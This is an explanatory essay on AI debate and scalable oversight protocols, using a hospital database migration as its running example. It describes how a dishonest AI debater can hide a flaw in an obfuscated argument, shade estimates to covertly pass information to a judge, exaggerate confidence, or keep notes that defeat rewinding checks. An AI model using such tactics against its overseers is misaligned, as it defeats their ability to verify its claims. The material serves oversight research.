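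That downside is reasonable to accept in training, where the aim is to teach models not to mislead, but less so at the hospital. If the judge refuses the move only because the agent exaggerated how much faster the new database will be, the hospital may keep a database that is about to fail. The exaggeration deserves a penalty, but the penalty could be separate from the decision about the records.

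### Cases made of weak evidence

Alice's total was wrong if any part of it was wrong, but many good arguments can hold even if one part fails. Suppose the agent argues that the old database is about to fail and offers five signs, such as slow searches and a warning from one of the disks. Before hearing them, the judge thinks failure has a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4. Each sign is twice as likely if the database is failing as if it is healthy, and the signs are independent. Together they multiply the odds by 2⁵, or 32, which gives odds of 8 to 1, or a chance of about 89 percent.

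The critic then shows that the disk warning came from a faulty sensor. The remaining four signs give odds of 4 to 1, or 80 percent. The agent's case is nearly as strong as before, but a judge who applied the single-flaw rule strictly would rule against the agent.

Irving and colleagues propose that debaters state how confident they are in each point. An opponent could then attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it. If the agent had presented the disk warning as a slight indication that might well be false, the critic would gain little by showing it was false. To win, the critic would have to show that the agent should have trusted the warning even less. They want experiments before anyone relies on this proposal, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

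An agent has to state its confidence in the combined evidence as well as in each part. If one overloaded cable caused all five signs, the agent could be right about each sign separately and badly wrong about what they show together. Scoring can also reward exaggeration. Suppose a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true, and one debater says 98 percent while the other says 99.99. A judge who rewards whoever put more confidence in what turned out to be true will favour the exaggerator 98 times in 100. The remedy is a scoring rule that penalises confident mistakes heavily enough to outweigh those small gains.

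Sometimes a debate is too short to present all the relevant evidence. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyses a simplified debate in which the debaters never lie. They take turns revealing facts, *N* each in total, and the judge draws the correct conclusion from whatever they reveal. If the answer depends on at most *N* facts, either debater can reveal them all, so the debate reaches the truth. If it depends on more, the debate may not. Suppose the question is whether thirty records contain an even number of errors, each record is as likely as not to have one, and each debater can show ten records. The judge starts with a 50 percent estimate that the number is even, and seeing any twenty records leaves that estimate unchanged. No rule about silence would help, because the judge needs to see all thirty.

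### A pixel that Bob does not reveal

In some games, silence really is an admission. Irving and colleagues built a website where two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue over which it is before a judge who can't see it. Each debater may reveal one pixel to the judge during the game. They can lie in words, but a revealed pixel is always genuine.

Suppose the photograph shows a cat. Alice marks a small rectangle and says its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, can't agree that it is an eye, so he says the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also make the top or bottom of the rectangle green. They go on until they disagree about the colour of a single pixel and Bob has no plausible story left, at which point Alice reveals the pixel and wins.

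Most of the time, neither debater has to reveal the one pixel allowed. If Alice says that a pixel is green and it is actually brown, Bob can reveal it and win at once. If he doesn't, the judge can take his silence as an admission that the pixel is green. Alice can therefore establish the colours of many pixels without revealing any.

The inference works because Bob can see the photograph and knows whether the claim is true. He also has no better use for his pixel, because catching one lie wins the game. The affirmative team with four unanswered objections, by contrast, may have known exactly what was wrong with them but lacked the time to say so.

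Irving and colleagues played the game informally and found lying extremely difficult when the players knew how to play. They gave no win rates and left proper experiments for later, so this is only an encouraging demonstration. Photographs are also an easy case, because every dispute can end at a pixel that both debaters can see.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Physics questions were harder. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how a team at OpenAI tested debate with human debaters in the second half of 2019. One debater defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a worse one by any means available. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. A typical one asks whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90 percent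 of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

In free discussion, the dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand them, and steered attention away from their weak points. The team therefore introduced a structure in which both debaters set out a few claims at once and then raised objections. Each could concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection became the subject of the next round, and whoever won that round won the debate. The team required both sides to build a case and allowed both to attack, partly because a colleague had warned that policy debate was known to have imbalances between attack and defence.

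Under these rules a debater could leave many points unanswered, but if the debate ended with every objection conceded, the judge was to assume that each would more likely than not have held up under debate. Barnes and colleagues doubted this inference. Suppose an honest debater has a 90 percent chance of winning if it concedes a petty, false objection. If it challenges the objection, the whole debate may be decided by a fiddly point that it would win only 80 percent of the time, so it does better to concede the objection even though it is false.

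A worse problem appeared in a debate about two pipes that squirt water. Beth Barnes, who played both sides, was sure that without friction the water from both pipes must travel equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could appeal to Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed. The principle seemed to show higher pressure in one pipe, and higher pressure should send the water further. The honest side was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say where it went wrong.

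People often know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. If the cash in a shop's safe is £50 short of the accounts, the owner knows that the records contain a mistake or leave out a loss, but not which entry to correct. Similarly, Barnes could tell from the perpetual motion argument that the conclusion was false, but not which step was wrong.

Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. An obfuscated argument is a false argument whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate. They also had a general recipe for making one:

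1. Alice wants to defend a false conclusion. She picks some statement A that neither debater can settle and that seems about 50 percent likely.
2. She makes two claims: that A is true, and that if A is true, her conclusion follows. Exactly one of these is false. If A is false, it is the first. If A is true, it is the second, because the conclusion is false.
3. She supports each claim with two more, using new statements that neither debater can settle, and arranges them so that there is still only one false claim among the four.
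4. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims. One is false, and neither debater knows which.

Bob knows the conclusion is false, so he knows the flaw exists. But if he has to choose a claim to challenge, his chance of choosing the flawed one is about one in a thousand. Nearly every time, the judge will check the claim he picked, find nothing wrong with it, and side with Alice.

The prime-counting debate fails in the same way when the debaters are less able. Suppose both know how many primes there are below one million, but they can count exactly only in ranges of about a thousand numbers and must estimate for anything larger. Alice overstates the total by eight and spreads the excess across the small ranges. If her estimates are good enough to add few other errors, roughly eight of the thousand small ranges contain a mistake. Bob can no longer tell which half is wrong at each step,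 so he guesses, and he will probably end up in a range where Alice's figure is correct. The single-flaw rule, which keeps the debate short, relies on Bob always being able to find the flaw.

The policy debate convention is no better for Bob. If unanswered claims count as conceded, he can dispute a handful of the 1,024 claims and concedes the rest. A rule that he must name the flaw or lose has nearly the same effect, since he can name one only by luck. Barnes and colleagues used such a rule, assuming that an argument was correct if the other debater couldn't show a flaw in it. Under either rule, a liar gains by making the argument too large for anyone to check, including Alice.

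A rule that let Bob win by truthfully saying there must be a mistake somewhere could also let a dishonest critic defeat a long argument that is entirely correct. The judge sees a complicated argument that one debater vouches for and the other says contains an error, and the few steps that are checked all hold up. This looks almost the same whether the argument is sound or has one flaw among a thousand steps. Evidence from outside the argument, such as the impossibility of perpetual motion, might help. But Barnes and colleagues wanted the judge to settle one small claim instead of weighing two large arguments, because a judge outside the field is bad at weighing them.

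The pipes debate shows that such arguments can arise in practice, but because one person played both sides, it can't show how often an opponent would be stuck. Researchers have still treated the problem as serious. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety research, states that an opponent facing an obfuscated argument "can do no better than random guessing". *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes the dishonest debater as forcing a draw. When two models defend rival answers, a draw may at least limit the dishonest debater to half the reward. In the hospital case, the burden of persuasion settles the decision if there is a draw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues have since designed a protocol, described in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), in which the critic wins if neither side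 can find a flaw.

### Choosing a rule for the hospital

If the hospital requires each model to answer everything, it will get a thorough record, but it will also reward whichever model produces more points. Capping the number of points would remove much of the incentive to pile them up. If the negative had been limited to eight points, it would have had to choose its best eight, and the affirmative could have answered them all. But a cap doesn't stop the agent from packing a thousand doubtful steps into one point.

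Requiring an answer to only one decisive point rewards a critic that finds the weakest necessary step and an agent that claims no more than it can defend. The rule suits the objection about appointments with no room number. The agent has claimed that the move will preserve every appointment, and the critic can disprove this by pointing to the lines that drop some of them, whatever other evidence there is. The rule works badly for the agent's five signs of failure, because no single sign is necessary. It also gives an unscrupulous agent a reason to write code so tangled that the critic can't find the faulty line.

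The critic could instead win by showing that the agent's case is unreliable, without saying where it goes wrong. Tangled code would then count against the agent, but so would code written in good faith that is complicated because the hospital's records are. A critic could also defeat almost any large proposal by pointing out that large programs usually contain mistakes.

Irving and colleagues face a similar difficulty with debaters who plead ignorance, since debate is useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can know anything for certain. A debater who pleads ignorance therefore has to defend that claim. Suppose the question is who would win a certain board game, and Alice says the game will go on too long for a debate of 100 moves to settle. She then has to play it against Bob, trying to hold out while he tries to win quickly. If Bob wins within 100 moves, her plea fails.

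The hospital could similarly require its critic to support a charge of unreliability. The critic might plant ten known faults in a copy of the migration program and run the agent's own tests on it. If the tests catch only four, the agent's reported clean result on the real program is weak evidence that the program works, even though the critic hasn't found a fault in it. If they catch all ten, the critic needs a reason to doubt the program beyond its length.

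## Protocols that prove something about unequal roles

In the simplest debate, Alice makes one proposal and Bob replies with one objection. Irving and colleagues describe this debate with a statement of the form that there is a proposal the judge accepts whatever the objection. In symbols, the statement is ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, where q is the question, x is Alice's proposal, y is Bob's objection, and H is the judge, who returns 1 to accept and 0 to reject.

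The sentence gives Alice and Bob different jobs. Alice must find one proposal that withstands every objection Bob could raise, while Bob needs only one objection to whatever she proposes. An affirmative team choosing a plan is in much the same position as Alice. In the 2018 game, both models may propose and attack, but the mathematics behind the game has one side argue "yes" and the other "no".

If no such proposal exists, every proposal has an objection that makes the judge refuse. Exactly one of these two statements is true, so one debater always has a way to win, as *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) points out for a similar model. The theory has no ties and needs no burden of persuasion, because H is a program that always returns a verdict.

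Without Bob's reply, the sentence becomes "there is a proposal that the judge accepts", which is consultancy. Consultancy suits questions whose answers are easy to check once somebody supplies them. With more turns, the judge can settle harder questions. Irving and colleagues prove that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, a fast judge can settle any question that a computer could settle with memory that also grows polynomially, however long the computer took. Complexity theorists call this class of questions PSPACE.

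The prime-counting debate shows how the work divides over many turns. Alice has to supply the counts for both halves of every disputed range, while Bob only says which half is wrong. To do this reliably, he has to know the true count for at least one of the halves, so his job is harder than it looks. Irving and colleagues could ignore this difficulty because their proof gives both debaters unlimited computing power. Much of the later theory tries to give Bob a job he can do with limited computing power.

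### One guarantee for each side

A judge who refused everything would never approve a bad proposal, and would be useless. A protocol therefore needs two guarantees. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, define them with two numbers, *c* and *s*, where *c* is above one half and *s* is below it:

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, an honest proposer wins with probability at least *c*, whatever the critic does.
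- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, an honest critic holds the proposer's chance of winning to at most *s*, whatever the proposer does.

Completeness limits the chance of a wrong refusal to 1 − *c*, and soundness limits the chance of a wrong approval to *s*. As long as both guarantees hold, the designer can make the two roles as unequal as they like, because an honest player can do well in either one.

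"Honest" means following the strategy that the protocol prescribes. Completeness doesn't guarantee that a true claim will be accepted if its defender is incompetent, and soundness doesn't guarantee that a false claim will be rejected if the critic misses the flaw. The theorems here don't establish whether training produces models that follow the prescribed strategies.

The values of *c* and *s* don't have to be close to 1 and 0, because a judge can repeat the debate and take the majority verdict. With *c* = 3/5 and *s* = 2/5, about 130 debates reduce the chance of either kind of mistake to 1 percent.

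### Writing out the whole argument

The 2023 protocol is called doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debaters and the judge. An honest debater does only slightly more work than solving the problem would take, and the judge does far less.

Suppose the solution takes a million steps, and Alice writes down the result of each one. If her final answer is wrong, at least one step doesn't follow from the earlier results it relies on. Bob repeats the work and names such a step, and the judge checks only that step. If Bob names nothing, Alice's answer stands.

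Bob's silence counts as agreement here, as it would in a policy round. But it is much safer to infer agreement here, because Bob has Alice's complete argument and can go through all of it with about as much effort as she spent writing it.

Alice must leave nothing out, which makes Bob's job possible. This requirement also restricts the protocol to questions with a complete written argument that people could check given enough time. In their later work on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this restriction a significant sacrifice. A model that writes software would have to document how and why every piece of the code works and answer every plausible criticism in advance.

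The protocol has a version for proposed plans, which the 2023 paper describes as among the most important cases for safety. Alice writes the plan and a step-by-step argument that it will work, and Bob may challenge any step. At the hospital, the agent would have to justify every part of tonight's move, while the critic would need to name only one faulty part.

Many steps depend on human opinion, and people disagree. In the 2023 paper's example, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The model leaves out one study because of a flaw in the study's methods, and estimates that a human rater would agree about the flaw with probability 3/4. If Bob challenges this, human raters look at the study. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4, and otherwise Bob wins.

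This version needs an extra assumption, because many small errors in such estimates could add up to a wrong conclusion. It assumes that if every judgement shifted by one percentage point, the chance of a final "yes" would shift by less than *K* points, for some fixed *K*. Under this assumption, the protocol achieves the 3/5 and 2/5 guarantees, and the number of human judgements depends on *K* but not on the length of the argument.

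That number can be constant and still be impractically large. With *K* = 1, the protocol as written tolerates an error of only 1 in 600 in Alice's estimate, and it has the judge collect about 20 million opinions on the disputed step to measure it. Proofs often use generous constants, though, and the computer-checked version of the theorem has different ones.

The tolerance also leaves Alice some freedom. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that she can shade each estimate slightly up or down, still win, and use the pattern to convey information about something the judge never asked. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose an additional check for errors that persist over several rounds, which reduces how much she can convey this way but requires more work from the judge. More generally, a debater can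 often choose which true things to say and in what order. The hospital's agent might justify a safe move in a way that steers the hospital towards one supplier, without breaking either guarantee.

### Probabilities instead of a named flaw

Writing everything out loses the main advantage of the prime-counting debate, which is that it examines only one line of a huge argument. Prover-estimator debate is meant to keep the debate short without requiring Bob to find a flaw that nobody can find. Alice again divides her claim into subclaims, but Bob assigns a probability to each one instead of picking one to attack. Alice must then choose a subclaim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and a human judges the last one.

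Suppose Alice says that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it has factors, but finding them is infeasible. Alice divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into a thousand ranges and claims that no range contains one. Under the 2018 rules, Bob would have to name the range that does. Under this protocol, he can say that exactly one range contains a factor and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being that range. Alice earns a reward in proportion to his error. If she picks a range, it will almost certainly contain no factor, and Bob's estimate will be off by a thousandth.

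Alice, rather than Bob, now has to locate an error. In return, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest Alice there is a Bob who holds down her average reward, even when nobody can find the flaw in her argument. They describe the computation this Bob needs as comparable to Alice's.

Whether Bob's computation is comparable to Alice's depends on how many subclaims she uses in each step. His computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where *q* is that number. The factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and about 10⁸⁹ for 99, so the protocol is practical only if Alice divides her claim into a few subclaims at a time.

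The change also makes the task harder for an honest Alice. Suppose her conclusion is true and depends on 100 true subclaims. Bob calls each one 99 percent likely and treats them as independent. Each estimate is only one percentage point too low, so Alice gains little by correcting any one of them, but together they give her conclusion a probability of only 37 percent.

To rule this out, the completeness guarantee requires stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims must not make a large difference to the conclusion. Soundness doesn't require stability. If Alice has a true argument but every version she can produce is unstable, the protocol rejects it. The authors describe this as erring "on the side of safety" and regard it as unavoidable, since the protocol can't distinguish true arguments of this kind from false ones.

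Stability was difficult to define. An earlier version of the paper defined it using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, three of its authors, found the error and repaired the theorem.

The repaired theorem has two weaknesses. It holds on average over many questions, so it doesn't promise a correct result on any particular one. Bob's good strategy also depends on Alice's, so he may need a quite different strategy against a different Alice. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it.

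### Too sensitive, or pick one

The same three authors and Brown-Cohen published a protocol in October 2026 that removes both weaknesses. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, set it out roughly as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question.
2. She divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. A rule that everyone accepted beforehand, such as a majority vote, must give her answer when applied to them. Otherwise she loses.
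3. Bob calculates how sensitive her answer is to errors in the subclaims. If the sensitivity is above a fixed limit, Alice loses.
4. If it is within the limit, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using odds that come from the same calculation, and Alice has to defend it in the same way.
5. After a fixed number of levels, a human judges the last subclaim. Alice wins if her answer matches the human's, and Bob wins if it doesn't.

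Suppose a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of the published papers on it are sound and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If at most half do, she has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. Those papers are among the two thirds she claimed, so a paper picked at random from that group is misdescribed with probability at least (1/6) ÷ (2/3), or 1/4.

Suppose she says that 50 out of 99 papers support her. If even one of those 50 does not, she has no majority. A random check has only a 2 percent chance of finding that paper, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. The table extends the calculation to other claims about 99 papers. The sensitivity in the last column is one divided by the chance that a random check succeeds.

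| Papers Alice claims | Fewest false ones if she has no majority | Chance that one check finds a false one | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

If the limit is 4, Alice has to claim at least 66 papers. If she claims only 50, she loses at step 3, before Bob has looked at any of the papers.

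Papers aren't always interchangeable, so the general calculation lets Bob give the subclaims different weights. He makes the total weight as small as he can, while ensuring that any set of subclaims that would reverse Alice's answer if she were wrong about all of them has a combined weight of at least 1. That smallest total is the sensitivity, which mathematicians call fractional block sensitivity. Dividing a subclaim's weight by the total gives the probability that Bob picks it.

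For 66 papers, any 17 form such a set, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and the weights total 66/17, or about 3.9. If Alice's answer is wrong, she must have misdescribed enough subclaims to reverse it, so Bob picks a misdescribed one with probability at least one divided by the sensitivity.

If the limit is 4, a false claim at the top thus leads to a false subclaim at least a quarter of the time. Whether a paper is sound may itself need debating, and so may the points that decide this. With three levels, a single run ends on a false statement with probability at least (1/4)³, or 1/64. The chance of missing Alice's lie in all *n* runs is at most (63/64)ⁿ, which falls below 1 percent at 293 runs. If each claim had 99 subclaims, checking everything would mean examining 970,299 statements at the lowest level alone.

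Adding levels increases the number of runs needed. Five levels would require 4,714 runs for the same confidence. A more permissive limit also requires more runs. If the hospital accepted a sensitivity of 50 at each of three levels, it would need about 576,000. When the hospital sets the limit, it is therefore also deciding how much checking to do.

Bob now only needs to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion. Unlike in the prime-counting debate, he doesn't need to know which subclaim is false. If Alice has a true and sufficiently robust case, she wins every run by telling the truth at every level, whatever Bob does.

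Li and colleagues call honest play a dominant strategy for both players, meaning neither has to predict what the other will do. They expect this to make training more stable than under prover-estimator debate. This is plausible, but they report no training experiments.

Their result depends heavily on the rule in step 2. Everyone must agree beforehand that a majority of sound papers would settle the question, and a judge must be able to tell whether Alice's subclaims fit that rule. In real scientific disputes, people often disagree about the rule itself. For example, one side may want to count papers while the other says that a single large trial outweighs the rest.

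### How much checking is unavoidable

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better on the same arguments. They combine Bob and the judge into one checker, show it all the subclaims at every level from the start, and count every human judgement it consults. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at each of *d* levels, a checker that consults *m* judgements can be at most *m*/ρᵈ more likely, in absolute probability, to accept a true claim than a suitably chosen false one. With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, the checker needs at least 63 consultations (0.98 × 64, rounded up) to be right 99 percent of the time on both true and false claims. Their protocol uses 293, which is less than five times as many.

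This bound also applies to doubly-efficient debate. The judge there examines only one statement, but Bob first has to go through all of them, and the bound counts his consultations as well.

The proof treats human judgement as a black box, which the checker can query but not look inside. Some classical verification methods do far better because they use the internal structure of the computation being checked. Using them here would require reading the code of human judgement, which Li and colleagues think implausible. They suggest that a smaller relaxation of the black-box assumption might still allow better protocols.

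The same assumption makes the human's answer correct by definition at the bottom level. If the hospital's reviewers all wrongly believe that a certain backup format is reliable, the protocol will reach whatever conclusion follows from that belief, and its guarantees will still hold.

### True claims that lose

In this protocol, Alice's case must be true and also survive small errors. If 55 of the 99 papers support her, she has a majority and her claim is true, but under a limit of 4 she loses, even if nobody suggests that any paper is bad.

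Policy debaters would call this a burden of production, though an unusually demanding one. It differs from a high standard of proof because a judge who was certain that 55 papers support Alice would still have to rule against her.

Li and colleagues defend the requirement by saying that an argument deserves distrust if it depends on many uncertain judgements and fails when any one of them is wrong. A calculation supports them when the majority is as narrow as possible. Suppose a reviewer reads all 99 papers and has an independent 5 percent chance of misclassifying each one. If exactly 50 papers support the claim, the reviewer's count will miss the majority about two times in five.

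At 55 papers, however, random errors make the count wrong only about 1 percent of the time, so they are a poor reason to reject a claim of 55. The better reason is that a dishonest Alice needs only six false papers and can choose the six that look most convincing. The limit makes sense if the hospital suspects its agent of deceiving it, but is harsh if the hospital worries only about carelessness.

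The limit can also reward exaggeration. Suppose 60 papers support Alice. If she reports 60, she loses at once. If she reports 66, including six that don't support her, she passes the sensitivity test, and a single random check exposes her only 9 percent of the time. In a debate with one level, she would therefore win 91 percent of single runs by overstating a true claim. She would survive 17 runs only about one time in five, but that is still better than reporting accurately, which always loses. This is consistent with the theorems because the completeness guarantee applies only when a robust case exists.

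An honest proposer can often respond by building a better case. Suppose the hospital's agent claims that the appointments would be recoverable if the move went wrong, and it has made three separate backups, any one of which would be enough. The claim is false only if all three backups are bad, so checking any one of them would expose a false claim, and the claim's sensitivity is 1, the lowest possible. The agent could instead argue that the move will work because each of 400 steps in the program is correct. One faulty step would refute that argument, so its sensitivity is 400.

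Mathematical proofs have the second form, and that doesn't make a correct proof any less true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could submit such parts of an argument to a proof-checking program and save debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. The hospital could verify parts of its migration program this way, but it couldn't prove whether the staff will cope with the new system on Monday morning.

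The burden here falls on whoever makes the claim, and the protocol doesn't favor the status quo. If the agent said that the old database would last another year, it would need an equally robust case for that. With 55 papers on one side and 44 on the other, Alice can't win honestly by answering either yes or no. The hospital still has to do something tonight, and the protocol doesn't specify what to do when there is no robust case for either course.

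### Checking without an opponent

Soundness in all these protocols requires an honest Bob. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) argue that debate's assumption of two equally able models, one of them truthful, may be unrealistic. They remove Bob and let the judge make random checks.

The method of Chen and colleagues covers computations they call robust, whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the human judgements are wrong. The prover fixes its list of judgements before it knows which ones the judge will examine. Suppose the result stays correct despite errors in up to a tenth of the list. If the prover's result is false, more than a tenth of its entries must be wrong, and 44 random checks will find at least one wrong entry 99 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest designers could often make a computation robust by rephrasing a question or asking several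 people and taking the majority answer.

Li and colleagues place nearly the same requirement on Alice, and they note that this one is a special case of theirs in which every judgement has equal weight. Chen and colleagues also cite a proof that no efficient method of this kind can exist for all computations. If the result depends on every judgement being right, the judge has to check every one. The proposer therefore still has to supply a robust case when there is no opponent.

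It does raise the question of what the opponent was contributing. In the prime-counting debate, Bob knows enough to lead the judge straight to the error, so the judge needs only one check at the end. In the October protocol, Bob does a calculation and makes a random choice, and a judge with a computer could do both. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) shows more generally that a debate whose honest opponent is efficient can be converted into a protocol with one prover and the same guarantees. Somebody still has to do the opponent's work, though. An opponent is valuable when it can find errors with less effort than the judge can, and that advantage depends on the opponent being honest and capable.

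A judge who controls the computer running the prover can also rewind it. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), the judge saves the model's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks a different question. The model can't adjust its second answer to fit the first because the restored state contains no record of the first. In a small experiment that used an image classifier in place of human judgement, the judge consulted the classifier a median of about 76 times, even though the largest computation contained 67 million such judgements. The guarantee fails if the model can keep notes somewhere that the judge doesn't rewind. A hospital agent with access to files and a network would have many such places.

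These methods still assume a judge who carries out every check correctly. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, drop that assumption and put the whole burden on the model making the claim. The human reviewer chooses the checks, and only passed checks count towards acceptance, however good the model's explanation is. The reviewer accepts once the passed checks reach a threshold, and rejects after a single failure or if the permitted rounds run out first.

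The main example is a conference schedule that a model says has no conflicts. Suppose the schedule has to satisfy 100 requirements, such as a speaker not being in two rooms at once, and the reviewer checks one at random each time. A schedule with one conflict passes each check with probability 99 percent. To hold the chance of accepting a bad schedule to 5 percent, the reviewer needs 299 passed checks in a row, whereas checking every requirement once would take 100. Random checks are inefficient here because the claim is false if any one requirement fails. The October protocol, with a limit of 4, would reject such a claim immediately, while this one allows it but requires more checks.

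If the human reviewer makes a mistake in 1 percent of checks, the required number of checks rises to 302, and each one is another chance to wrongly reject a good schedule. Under Zhang and colleagues' formula, a conflict-free schedule is then guaranteed only about a 5 percent chance of being accepted. The true chance may be higher, since some mistakes would do no harm, but a hospital couldn't count on that.

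Stronger checks help far more than additional weak ones. To check the product of two large tables of numbers, a reviewer can use a short randomised calculation that catches a wrong product at least half the time. In Zhang and colleagues' worked example, five such checks limit the chance of accepting a wrong product to 3.3 percent, and a correct product passes at least 91 percent of the time. Repeating the full multiplication would be an exact check if the reviewer made no mistakes, but Zhang and colleagues assume that a person would get such a long calculation wrong about 6 percent of the time, which is more than the 5 percent chance of wrong acceptance they allow. These error rates are assumptions, so a hospital would have to measure how often its own reviewers make mistakes before it relied on either method.

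## What happens when one model proposes and another objects

The theory's guarantees hold for debaters who follow a prescribed strategy. Researchers have also run debates between models not trained to debate. These experiments show how much an opponent helps a real judge before either side has learned to exploit its role.

### Making the liar name a digit

Irving and colleagues ran the first such experiment in 2018, using pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that had learned to guess a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time with six pixels and 48.2 percent with four. In the debate, two programs that could see the whole picture took turns choosing which pixels to show the judge. One argued for the true digit, and the other tried to make the judge guess wrong. Both planned their moves by searching ahead, as a chess program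 does.

In one version, the lying program did not have to commit to a digit. It won if the judge chose any wrong digit, so it could adapt to whichever one the visible pixels resembled. The honest program won 74.4 percent of these games with six pixels and 59.7 percent with four. When the lying program had to commit to a digit before the first pixel was revealed, the honest program won 88.9 percent with six pixels and 85.2 percent with four.

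Requiring the liar to commit to an answer is like requiring a negative team to offer a counterplan instead of only attacking the plan. Not having to commit gave the liar a large advantage, especially when the judge saw only four pixels.

Duties may not explain all of that difference. Once both programs had named a digit, the judge had to choose between two digits instead of ten, which is easier. The uncommitted debater was also always the liar. The digit game didn't test the case where an honest critic faces an agent that misleads the judge, which could happen at the hospital. Letting the critic object without recommending anything would then help the honest side.

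A later study of image debates, *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, recommends letting both debaters propose the same answer. One debater would commit to an answer only after all the pixels were visible, "so that criticism still isn't free".

### A critic that may agree

Elasky and colleagues tested a critic that did not have to object. They told the critic in its prompts that it would lose if it attacked a correct solution or endorsed a wrong one. They used 976 programming-contest problems, with hidden tests to establish which solutions were correct, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In these puzzles, a model must work out a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one.

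In each of five pairings, the stronger model played both proposer and critic, and a weaker model from the same family judged. In one pairing, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5 percent of the puzzles on its own, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved only 12.5 percent.

They scored the judges by macro-F1, because plain accuracy flatters a judge that approves everything. If 60 of 100 solutions are correct, such a judge is 60 percent accurate and has never caught a mistake. Macro-F1 averages two scores:

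- For correct solutions, take twice the number approved and divide it by that same figure plus all the judge's errors.
- For wrong solutions, do the same with the number refused.

The judge that approves everything has an F1 score of 120/160, or 0.75, on correct solutions and 0 on wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.375, compared with 1 for a perfect judge.

On programming tasks, debate raised macro-F1 over open consultancy by 14.0 points on a 100-point scale for the larger Qwen pairing, but made no significant difference for OpenAI's gpt-oss models (+1.4) or the smaller Qwen pairing (−0.2). On puzzles, it raised macro-F1 by 14.0 points for Gemini and 15.7 for Claude Opus.

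The table shows the errors behind these scores. Each cell gives wrong approvals and then wrong refusals, as percentages of all verdicts.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Critic's opening only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 13.3 / 10.8 | 18.3 / 0.8 | 9.2 / 0.0 | 8.3 / 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 16.0 / 21.0 | 27.7 / 2.5 | 19.2 / 0.8 | 18.5 / 0.8 |
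| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 17.0 / 4.7 | 16.0 / 3.5 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 8.7 / 3.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 13.0 / 3.7 | 13.5 / 4.6 | 14.9 / 3.2 | 13.5 / 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 11.3 / 13.8 | 13.3 / 10.3 | 11.1 / 11.4 | 14.9 / 7.5 |

In the three pairings that improved, wrong approvals were 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points lower under full debate than under consultancy, while wrong refusals barely changed. Only about 26 percent of the larger Qwen model's programs were wrong, so its judge approved roughly 61 percent of the wrong programs under consultancy and still approved 33 percent under full debate.

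The critic's apparent contribution depends on the baseline. The Opus critic mainly prevented wrong approvals compared with consultancy, but mainly prevented wrong refusals compared with a judge who saw only the solution. Relative to the solution-only judge, wrong refusals fell from 21.0 to 0.8 percent, while wrong approvals rose slightly.

Rebuttals did not improve the score, although the duty to answer takes up most of a policy round. In the three pairings that gained, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94 to 99 percent of cases. Rebuttals did change the kind of error that the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, made. With them, it switched 104 verdicts from refusal to approval and only 28 the other way, so it approved more bad programs and refused fewer good ones.

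A follow-up post, *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added mathematics problems and reported that debate beat consultancy in five of eight pairings. In one of the new gains, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 on mathematics with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 when it saw only the solution. Debate had therefore only reversed the drop caused by letting the proposer argue alone.

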